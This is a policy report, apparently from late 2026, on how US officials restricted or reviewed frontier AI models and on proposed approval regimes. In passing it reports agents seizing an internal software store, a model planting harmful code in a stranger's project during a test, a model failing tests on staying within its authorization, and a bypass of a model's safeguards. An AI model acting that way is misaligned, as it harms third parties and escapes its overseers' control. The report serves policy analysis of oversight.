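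An elected legislature has the best claim to set the limit, after a public process of that kind. It could leave the regulator to apply the limit and require her to publish both the estimates she used and those she rejected. But a legislature represents only its own voters. If a system could cause a catastrophe everywhere, people in other countries would bear most of the harm from a wrongful approval despite having no say in the limit. A legislature that counted only harm to its own citizens would set the limit too high, for the same reason that a developer would.

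## United States decisions on particular models in 2026

In 2026, no federal law required developers to get permission before releasing a model. American officials nevertheless took two Anthropic models off the market in June, persuaded OpenAI to limit a launch later that month, and reviewed another OpenAI model before its release. The officials' main stated concern was that people would use these models for hacking.

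| Model | Who restricted it | Main evidence | Stated danger | Legal power | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | Anthropic's own account of the model's hacking ability | Attackers finding software flaws | None needed | Anthropic released a successor with safeguards on June 9 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Commerce Department | Amazon researchers' report of a way round Fable 5's safeguards | Use by foreign military intelligence | Export control law | The department withdrew its controls on June 30 |
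| GPT-5.6, June | OpenAI, at the White House's request | OpenAI's previews for officials | Security concerns | None cited | OpenAI planned to widen access within weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI, which limited the strongest hacking functions | OpenAI's tests; the government has not published its own | Hacking | None; the review was voluntary | OpenAI released the model on September 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI | OpenAI's internal tests | A model exceeding its authority | None needed | OpenAI scrapped the release |

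### From Mythos Preview to an executive order

Anthropic imposed the first restriction itself. In April it withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected organizations for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing. AFP reported, in Aletihad's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026), that Anthropic restricted the model because it could expose software vulnerabilities, and that concern about the model led to the executive order President Trump signed on June 2.

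Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on May 21 with technology executives present. He cancelled the event and told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Fortune (2026). Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, writes that phone calls from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders reportedly derailed the signing. The final version cut the government's access to a model from 90 days to 30.

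The order, as published in the Federal Register, directs officials to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the level at which a system becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models reach that level. A developer may ask for this judgement while a model is still in development, and may work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get the model first. The order does not call for any test of whether a model would evade human control.

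The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as part of an apparent shift from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. It also warns that the scheme could miss dangers if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow, or if the 30 days were too short.

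The Commerce Department already had a civilian office for this work, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI and its predecessor had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models since 2024 under publicly announced agreements. By May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined, and CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. Tillipman cites a Wall Street Journal report that, a week after the order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing about its assessments while they put the order into effect.

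### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. The two share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a government directive to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

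The letter did name a general danger. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports, from a copy seen by Reuters, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the second lets it require an export licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls the choice of the second ground odd. The directive went much further than the risk of diversion seems to require, because it cut off ordinary users in allied countries.

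Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes a broader explanation that an unnamed official gave Axios. The official said that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security apparatus was "hardened". This is an argument for waiting while defences improve, and it could apply however good Fable 5's safeguards were. But it is less well sourced than the export grounds, which are in a signed letter.

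Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the evidence that prompted the directive. Amazon researchers had found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave other models the same tasks. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the much older Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

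A regulator with the report and the models could verify this evidence by repeating the comparison. If Anthropic's account is right, the Amazon technique gave an attacker almost nothing new. But the comparison does not show that Fable 5 was safe. The underlying model had exceptional hacking ability, and Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a method that broadly bypassed the safeguards. The government had a reasonable worry but, as far as the public record shows, weak evidence that it had come true.

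It is also unclear who in government examined that evidence before the directive. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a congressional letter of June 18, asked for the factual basis and the technical evaluation. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

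The department lifted its controls in stages. On June 26 it dropped the licence requirement for a list of organizations and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Four days later Lutnick withdrew all the controls, citing his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models (quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Customers regained access to Fable 5 on July 1, nineteen days after the directive.

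By then Anthropic had trained a new automated filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the case for the original shutdown looks weaker still. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* describes the controls as being lifted in exchange for commitments. Lutnick publicly cited only diversion risk, so outsiders can't tell whether the new filter, the promises or a reassessment of the evidence mattered most.

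Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. It would score how much more an attacker could do with the bypass than with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much skill it requires and how easily others could discover it. The scale might have prevented the dispute, or at least limited it to disagreement over the first score. All four scores concern a person misusing a model, so the scale would not cover a model that started an attack by itself.

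### A request to OpenAI

On June 25, while Fable 5 was still offline, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI confirmed the request the next day in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), saying it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) instead reported that the government had approved the roughly 20 partner companies. If officials could reject a partner, they had more control than OpenAI's wording suggests.

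The public evidence came from OpenAI's tests, in which the strongest GPT-5.6 model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore rated the model below its "Critical" level of hacking ability. The company had been showing the model to officials for about a month. It accepted the limited launch as a short-term step but argued that the process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people defending computer systems, among others.

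OpenAI cited no order or legal power, so removing the restriction did not require anyone to withdraw a formal decision. Axios reported that, according to OpenAI, the government supported a wider launch soon unless the extra testing raised concerns.

### The confidential framework and the Astra review

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the framework the June order called for, but it did not disclose the document or its testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials discussed the framework the next day with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results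 of a review, or even disclose that it took place.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first model that the press expected to go through the new process. The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly building Astra*, citing The Information, reported that the planned review required official approval before public release. The executive order does not require this approval. Sam Altman said afterwards that the review was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it" (quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*).

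Altman called the review productive, but the public does not know what the government tested or found. OpenAI published some of its own evidence. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, OpenAI's model had built a complete attack on a hardened browser, broken out of the browser's protected environment and run commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI had paused parts of the model's development in August, when early tests suggested it might reach the "Critical" level. The company planned to reserve the most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers.

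OpenAI also said the model refused 91.5% of attempts to get around its restrictions on hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once against the new model and a 99.5% chance against the old one. Such safeguards therefore also depend on the company noticing and blocking people who keep trying.

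In June the White House asked for limits on a model that its developer rated below the "Critical" level. In September OpenAI released Astra, a model above that level, after a government review, and the government announced no objection. Officials may have had good reasons for treating the two models differently, such as Astra's stronger safeguards or better defences in the government's own systems. Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether the two decisions followed the same standard. In December, three months after Astra's release, the UK AI Security Institute's results on its hardest test network gave outsiders some independent evidence of the model's hacking ability.

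### The September accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called the document "morally binding".

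Release is still the default under the accord. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for seeing that problems are fixed. The controls must address biological and chemical threats as well as hacking. They must also stop models from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways, which makes the accord more relevant to loss of control than the June order.

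The auditors have no common test to apply. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the document does not specify a testing method or create a government-appointed auditor, and it leaves the companies to develop standards together. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that meetings to develop these standards may raise antitrust concerns. It also notes that the signatories said only that turning the commitments into law might make sense "over time".

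On December 3 the companies agreed to some dates, Reuters reports. By the end of the year they are to announce how they will implement the internal controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards, and each company aims to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The dates are specific enough for outsiders to notice if a company misses one, but a company could meet them all with weak standards.

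### Licensing or voluntary review?

Transformer argues that the Fable 5 shutdown created a licensing regime in practice, since the government showed that it could and would force a model off the market. It calls this the worst version of licensing because officials acted after release, without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. The anonymous official's account supports the comparison with licensing, since it says the government first asked Anthropic to hold the model back and compelled the company when it refused. OpenAI received its own request less than two weeks later, so it had reason to think that refusing might also lead to compulsion.

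Defenders of the "voluntary" label can point out that the executive order expressly avoids creating a licence. The Commerce Department shut down Fable 5 under export law, which predates the order and does not depend on it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its own limited launch as voluntary, in contrast to what happened to Anthropic. No public case shows the government punishing a developer for declining a review under the finished framework. The Congressional Research Service takes the freedom to decline seriously, listing it as a possible gap in coverage.

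Tillipman thinks review under the order could be sincerely intended as voluntary and still become a requirement, because the government is a major customer of the developers. An agency could favour bidders whose models had been reviewed, and later exclude the others. Similarly, FedRAMP, a security programme for cloud services, began as guidance, became in practice a condition of selling to federal agencies, and was eventually written into law. Developers had also seen the government label Anthropic a supply chain risk and order agencies to stop using its technology because of a contract dispute, though a court temporarily blocked both measures. Tillipman's prediction is plausible, but it dates from June, before officials had finished the framework, and Tillipman does not identify an agency that had already made the review a condition of a contract.

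The arrangement lacks two essential parts of approval regulation: a requirement that developers apply, and a published rule on what evidence would be enough. Yet after the government acted against Fable 5, Anthropic effectively had the burden of proof, because it had to satisfy officials before restoring the model. Review under the framework is voluntary, but a developer that skips it could still face an export order. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases if a statute makes the process transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Several proposals for such a statute exist.

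### The case for secrecy and its limits

Officials have a good reason to keep some of the process secret. Tillipman criticizes the framework but accepts that a benchmark that disclosed its prompts, attack methods or scoring rules would be easy to game. Attackers could also learn from it. The NSA also has classified information about foreign hackers that a civilian office may lack.

This is a reason to hide the test questions, but not what kind of hacking ability makes a model "covered" or what happens next. At present, the NSA's director can label a model "covered" without a request from its developer, and the developer has no guaranteed right to see the assessment. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. Tillipman proposes a published method, accredited outside testers and a confidential annex for the classified threats, with CAISI in charge of the public standard.

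Secrecy also gives some companies an advantage over others. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview of the framework. Smaller laboratories complained too, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). A company that has read the rules can prepare its evidence before it applies, while its rivals have to guess. Anthropic says it worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach behind the June order. That work probably gave officials useful technical knowledge, but it also gave a leading company early influence over rules its competitors could not read.

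On September 9 a group of AI policy advocates urged Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could see it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban would matter because the British institute publishes much of the best independent evidence about American models. The institute's December results suggest that OpenAI, at least, could still share its models.

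Discretion has some value when officials face a new danger, since a detailed rule may not anticipate it. The government stopped Fable 5 within three days of its release, which a slower formal procedure might not have allowed. But the need for speed does not explain why the public still had no technical evaluation months later. Officials could have acted first and published their reasons afterwards, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. Transformer says the administration's existing feud with Anthropic made it hard to tell whether safety was the real motive. Published reasons would have made that easier to judge.

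### What hacking cases show about loss of control

The NSA's benchmark could help a regulator identify models that need strong containment, but it would not show whether a model tends to attack without being asked.

The Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 on June 30 after considering whether foreign users might obtain it. Less than four weeks later, during the British institute's hacking test, the model tried to plant harmful code in a stranger's software project. The test conditions were unusual, so the incident does not prove that the department was wrong to clear the model for its customers, but the department's published reasons for the decision did not concern such behaviour.

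The government's measures also applied mainly to people outside the companies. OpenAI began its limited launch of GPT-5.6 on June 26. That day and the next, AI agents in OpenAI's research network took control of an internal software store, one of the steps that preceded the Hugging Face breach. Choosing GPT-5.6's first 20 customers carefully could not have prevented this. The export directive did apply inside Anthropic, but only by barring its foreign employees, which would reduce the risk of espionage more than the risk of a model escaping.

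Anthropic's remedy for Fable 5 has a similar limit. A filter that recognizes harmful requests can stop a person from misusing a model, but the request that led Mythos 5 to attack a stranger's project was for an authorized hacking exercise. Comparing a model with its rivals would not help much either, because each model that might escape adds its own risk.

The shutdown shows that the American government can stop public use of a leading model within hours, which is useful evidence about whether a release can be reversed. But the shutdown worked only because Anthropic controlled the models and obeyed.

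OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra was the one most closely related to loss of control. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) reports that OpenAI withheld the model partly because it fell short on "staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI designed the tests and set the standard for passing them, and no regulator had to decide whether to agree.

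## Existing laws and proposed approval bodies

In December 2026, no law in the European Union or the United States required a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model. China required something close to permission, but mainly to control the content AI services provide to the public.

| Jurisdiction | Must anyone give permission? | Evidence due by release | After a serious incident |
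|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | No, but the Commission can later have a model withdrawn | Tests and a risk assessment | Report "without undue delay" |
| California | No | A safety framework and summaries of risk assessments, both published | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, from January 2027 | No, but large developers must file their details | Much the same as in California | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
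| Illinois, from January 2027 | No, but large developers must file their details | Much the same, with a framework and a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Same deadlines as New York |
| China | In effect yes, for services offered to the public | A security assessment that includes tests of content | Correct the fault and report it |

### European duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Developers that follow the voluntary code of practice also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, but they do not have to wait for a reply before releasing the model.

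Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore reverse a release, but it has to find the problem first, whereas approval regulation would put the burden of proof on the developer.

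A panel of 60 independent scientists, set up in June, can help the Commission find problems. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) explains that the panel can issue an alert about a specific risk, which activates the Commission's powers to investigate. At least 80% of its members must come from the EU and a few neighbouring countries. That may exclude many people who know the leading models best, since most of those models are American or Chinese.

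The duty to report serious incidents under the EU AI Act may not cover some cases of loss of control. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident before they added rules for general-purpose models. The definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so a model breaking into another company's computers might not count. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment, but do not bind developers or courts.

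It is also unclear whether the Act applies to models that are not on the EU market. The main model in the Hugging Face breach was an internal prototype, so the argument that OpenAI had to report the breach rests largely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and which OpenAI released during the incident. OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office. It did not report the RubyGems attack, and it has not said whether it reported the Australian one. An American company therefore sometimes tells European officials about its failures, but it has some choice about which ones to report.

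### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on January 1, 2027. All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarize their risk assessments for each new model. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois law let a developer publish this summary when it releases the model, so a regulator may see the evidence only after customers have the model.

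In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not safety. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that New York's regulator can write further rules as needed, a power that California's regulator lacks.

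Illinois is the only one of the three to require an outside audit, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor gets access to unredacted documents, may have no financial interest in the developer and may not accept a fee that depends on the findings. But the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. The developer also chooses its auditor and may redact the report before sending the state a copy.

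The penalties are small for companies of this size. Illinois can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, $3 million is 0.015% of revenue. The maximum European fine for the same developer would be $600 million.

All three states also set a high threshold for reporting incidents. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" apply only after harm has happened, and for a loss of control the harm must be death or bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". LawAI says no developer can confidently judge whether a deception does this. An agent that escaped its environment and attacked another company would often fall outside the definition. Even when an incident qualifies, California requires the report to include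 only its date, why it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description.

LawAI recommends that California instead list events anyone can observe, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, and require a report whether or not harm follows. It also wants developers to report near misses, and the state to be able to demand records, question staff and examine the systems involved. These changes would give a regulator evidence to check, which a short description does not.

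The GW Regulatory Studies Center finds that the three laws together come surprisingly close to the EU's AI Act. The comparison is fair for the duties to publish and report, but none of the states can take a model off the market.

Defenders of the state laws argue that governments do not yet know enough to do more. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy without entrenching rules that turn out not to work. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The argument is strongest if the laws collect the evidence that later rules would need. California's law does not yet do that well, because its definition of a reportable incident would miss many of the incidents of 2026.

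### China's registration system

Since August 2023, China has required providers to complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilize people. The procedure is formally a registration with the Cyberspace Administration of China, but providers cannot lawfully launch without completing it, so it works much like approval.

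Under a 2024 technical document, providers should test their models on at least 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. This gives officials a repeatable test and a numerical pass mark, both of which American and European law lack. But the official list of risks mostly covers subversive content, discrimination, privacy violations and similar problems. A model could answer every question acceptably and still try to escape its environment when a task proved impossible.

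The 2023 rules also exempt developers that do not offer their technology to the Chinese public, so the rules would not cover a model still in internal testing. A provider that finds its service producing illegal content must stop the output, correct the model and report to the authorities. Separate rules from 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. Both deadlines are much shorter than any of the American ones.

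### Bills in Congress

The bill closest to a federal approval system is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, which would include tests for loss of control. Developers that deployed a system without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill would not require systems to pass the tests, so a developer could still release one that had terrible results. The department would later recommend a permanent scheme to Congress.

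Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone further and proposed a pause in AI development. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on January 3, 2027. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has won a seat in the next Congress and has pledged to introduce a safety bill.

Federal action could also weaken the existing rules. A December 2025 executive order directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and the president later asked Congress, in a policy framework, to override state laws on AI development. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* nevertheless points to signs of agreement that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three state laws.

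### A public agency or an industry body

The heads of two AI companies have proposed national bodies to review AI models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June 2026 for a federal agency based on the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block unsafe models. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed in July that developers fund a standards body under government oversight. It would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that polices American stockbrokers. TechCentral describes both plans.

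The body Hassabis proposed would test models for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for deception and other risks from AI agents. Independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

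The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI praised the plan within a day. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, was more skeptical, arguing that comparable international bodies, such as the Basel committee on banking, worked because countries and firms faced real consequences for ignoring them. The plan's voluntary stage is meant to be temporary, but Hassabis would make the tests compulsory only after they had proved "effective and robust", and nobody has said who would decide that. Tests for loss of control may never meet that standard, so the voluntary stage could last indefinitely.

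Amodei's agency would not have this problem, but it would need staff who can judge what developers tell it, and it would compete with the developers to hire them. The Trump administration has shown little interest in such an agency. Sriram Krishnan, its senior AI adviser until the end of June, said "there will not be an FDA for AI".

*Certified Safe* proposes the most detailed approval scheme. It would apply only to the largest projects, whose developers would need approval for large-scale training and again for deployment. The main incidents of 2026 would have come between the two approvals, so the scheme would prevent similar ones only if the first approval set conditions on containment and internal testing, and inspectors checked that the developer was keeping to them.

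### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that the government set the results regulation must achieve and license private companies to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these private regulators, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would supervise the regulators and could withdraw their licences.

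Private regulators could bring in expertise that governments cannot afford, and their methods could change faster than statutes. But a government would have difficulty checking the results of one that oversees frontier AI. It could judge a private regulator of self-driving cars by counting crashes, but a year without a loss of control over AI would be unsurprising even if the regulator were useless.

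Competition could also reward leniency. Suppose five private regulators each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model. A developer that could consult all five and hire the most favourable would have a 41% chance of a wrongful pass, compared with 10% if it were assigned one regulator.

California has adopted part of the idea. Under two laws signed in September 2026, the state will register everyone who audits AI companies for compliance with state law and give special credentials to "independent verification organizations". But Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that no developer needs an audit to do business in the state. Developers have an incentive to get one because it may reduce their legal liability.

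In November, state officials, advised by Hadfield and three other experts, recommended making the system compulsory. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum standards, and developers would undergo independent tests during training, development and deployment. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. Licensed verifiers would give the state their unredacted findings, which would close one of the gaps in the Illinois law.

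California could order an immediate shutdown if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that the order would take effect before a court reviewed it, although the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, then investigate. This would be more orderly than the federal shutdown of Fable 5, for which the government gave no detailed reasons. An order would work only if the developer could still shut the model down, so the plan would require developers to demonstrate that they can.

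Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with outside audits and a shutdown requirement in 2024. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he changed course after the incidents of 2026. The agencies' recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

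### Supervising companies or building capacity

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that regulation should focus on frontier AI companies instead of individual models. Supervisors would follow a company's security, internal use of AI and safety decisions throughout the year, much as bank examiners do. Such supervisors would have been better placed than a reviewer at release to notice the weeks of warnings before the Hugging Face breach. They could also use methods that do not fit a single approval decision, such as the "comprehension audits" proposed on LawAI's site. Staff would explain to an independent auditor the research that AI has helped them write, and work on it would stop if they could not show that they understood it.

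Without an approval requirement, however, a supervised company can go ahead unless supervisors step in to stop it. It doesn't have to wait while they decide, as an applicant for approval would.

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, of LawAI, argue that governments should build the capacity to regulate but avoid imposing strict rules too early. Their reasoning resembles the economic case for waiting, because a government that gathers information and hires experts now can choose better rules later. LawAI's recommendations for California suggest that this capacity might include quarterly risk reports and the power to update the list of reportable incidents without a new law.

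The plan avoids many wrongful refusals, and it would leave any later approval body better prepared. But it assumes that the government will still be able to act when it has learned enough. By then the industry may be powerful enough to block new rules, as Callander warns, or the first clear evidence of danger may be a disaster. Winter and Bullock's approach would be safer if the government also had, from the start, an emergency power to stop a model.

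The table compares these plans. Where a plan leaves its funding unspecified, the table lists the most likely arrangement. The last column is a judgement based on the incentives, since nobody has tried any of the plans on frontier AI.

| Proposal | Who decides | Where expertise comes from | Who pays | Likelier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's agency | Federal officials | Government staff | Taxpayers or applicants | Wrongful refusal, once it has a record to defend |
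| Hassabis's standards body | Developers at first, later the body | Outside experts and industry | Developers | Wrongful approval |
| *Certified Safe* | A regulator, before training and before deployment | Government staff and required experiments | Taxpayers or applicants | Wrongful refusal |
| Hadfield and Clark's private regulators | Licensed companies, within government goals | Competing private firms | Developers | Wrongful approval |
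| Continuous supervision | Developers, unless supervisors step in | Examiners inside the companies | Probably developers | Wrongful approval |
| Winter and Bullock's approach | Developers for now | Experts the government recruits | Taxpayers | Wrongful approval now, fewer errors later |

### Capture

Critics expect any of these bodies to suffer regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. This could happen because companies lobby the regulator, because it depends on them for information, or because its officials hope to work for them.

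There is some evidence of lobbying. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly records that legislators removed compulsory independent audits from SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". State officials recommended compulsory audits a year later, but only after a series of cyberattacks revived the idea.

Dependence on the companies is better documented. METR investigated the Hugging Face breach using about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's services, which OpenAI supplied free. TNW reports that METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which had taken part in the attack, to read the agents' messages, and that the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. A public budget could cover this cost fairly cheaply, since 80 investigations at the same price would cost $32 million. It would be harder to find a capable model not made by one of the companies under investigation.

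Rif Saurous, who works at the auditor METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors were under "soft pressure" to keep good relationships with developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Developers and their overseers also recruit from the same small group of experts. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. None of this shows that anyone's judgement was biased.

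Some opponents of licensing conclude that governments should rely on courts instead. An article summarized on LawAI's site argues that licensing invites regulatory capture and requires agreement about the danger in advance, whereas strict liability (payment for harm regardless of fault) avoids both problems. Courts are probably harder to capture, but liability is weakest against harms larger than a company's assets.

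A better reply from supporters of approval is that the way a regulator chooses and pays its auditors can reduce capture. California's experts recommend licences the state can revoke and suggest that officials, not developers, could assign the auditors. A field experiment in Gujarat, India, supports this reply. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

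The experiment worked partly because someone could measure the pollution again. An AI regulator could likewise repeat a containment test or recount missed alarms. But if an auditor reported that a model was trustworthy, the regulator would have nothing comparable to measure. Random assignment would then remove one source of bias without showing whether the auditor was right.

### Protection for incumbents

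Approval has fixed costs, which large companies can bear more easily. A $20 million review would take 4% of a developer's annual revenue if it earns $500 million, but 0.1% if it earns $20 billion. Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, gives some evidence that such costs matter. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer et al., 2022) found that about a third of apps left Google's app store after the law took effect and that the number of new apps fell by half.

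Proponents reply that they would exempt small developers, which the privacy law mostly did not do. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems, and the American state laws put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. These provisions mainly protect companies far from the frontier. A company trying to catch up would still bear the full cost just as it began to threaten the incumbents, unless the regulator charged fees in proportion to revenue.

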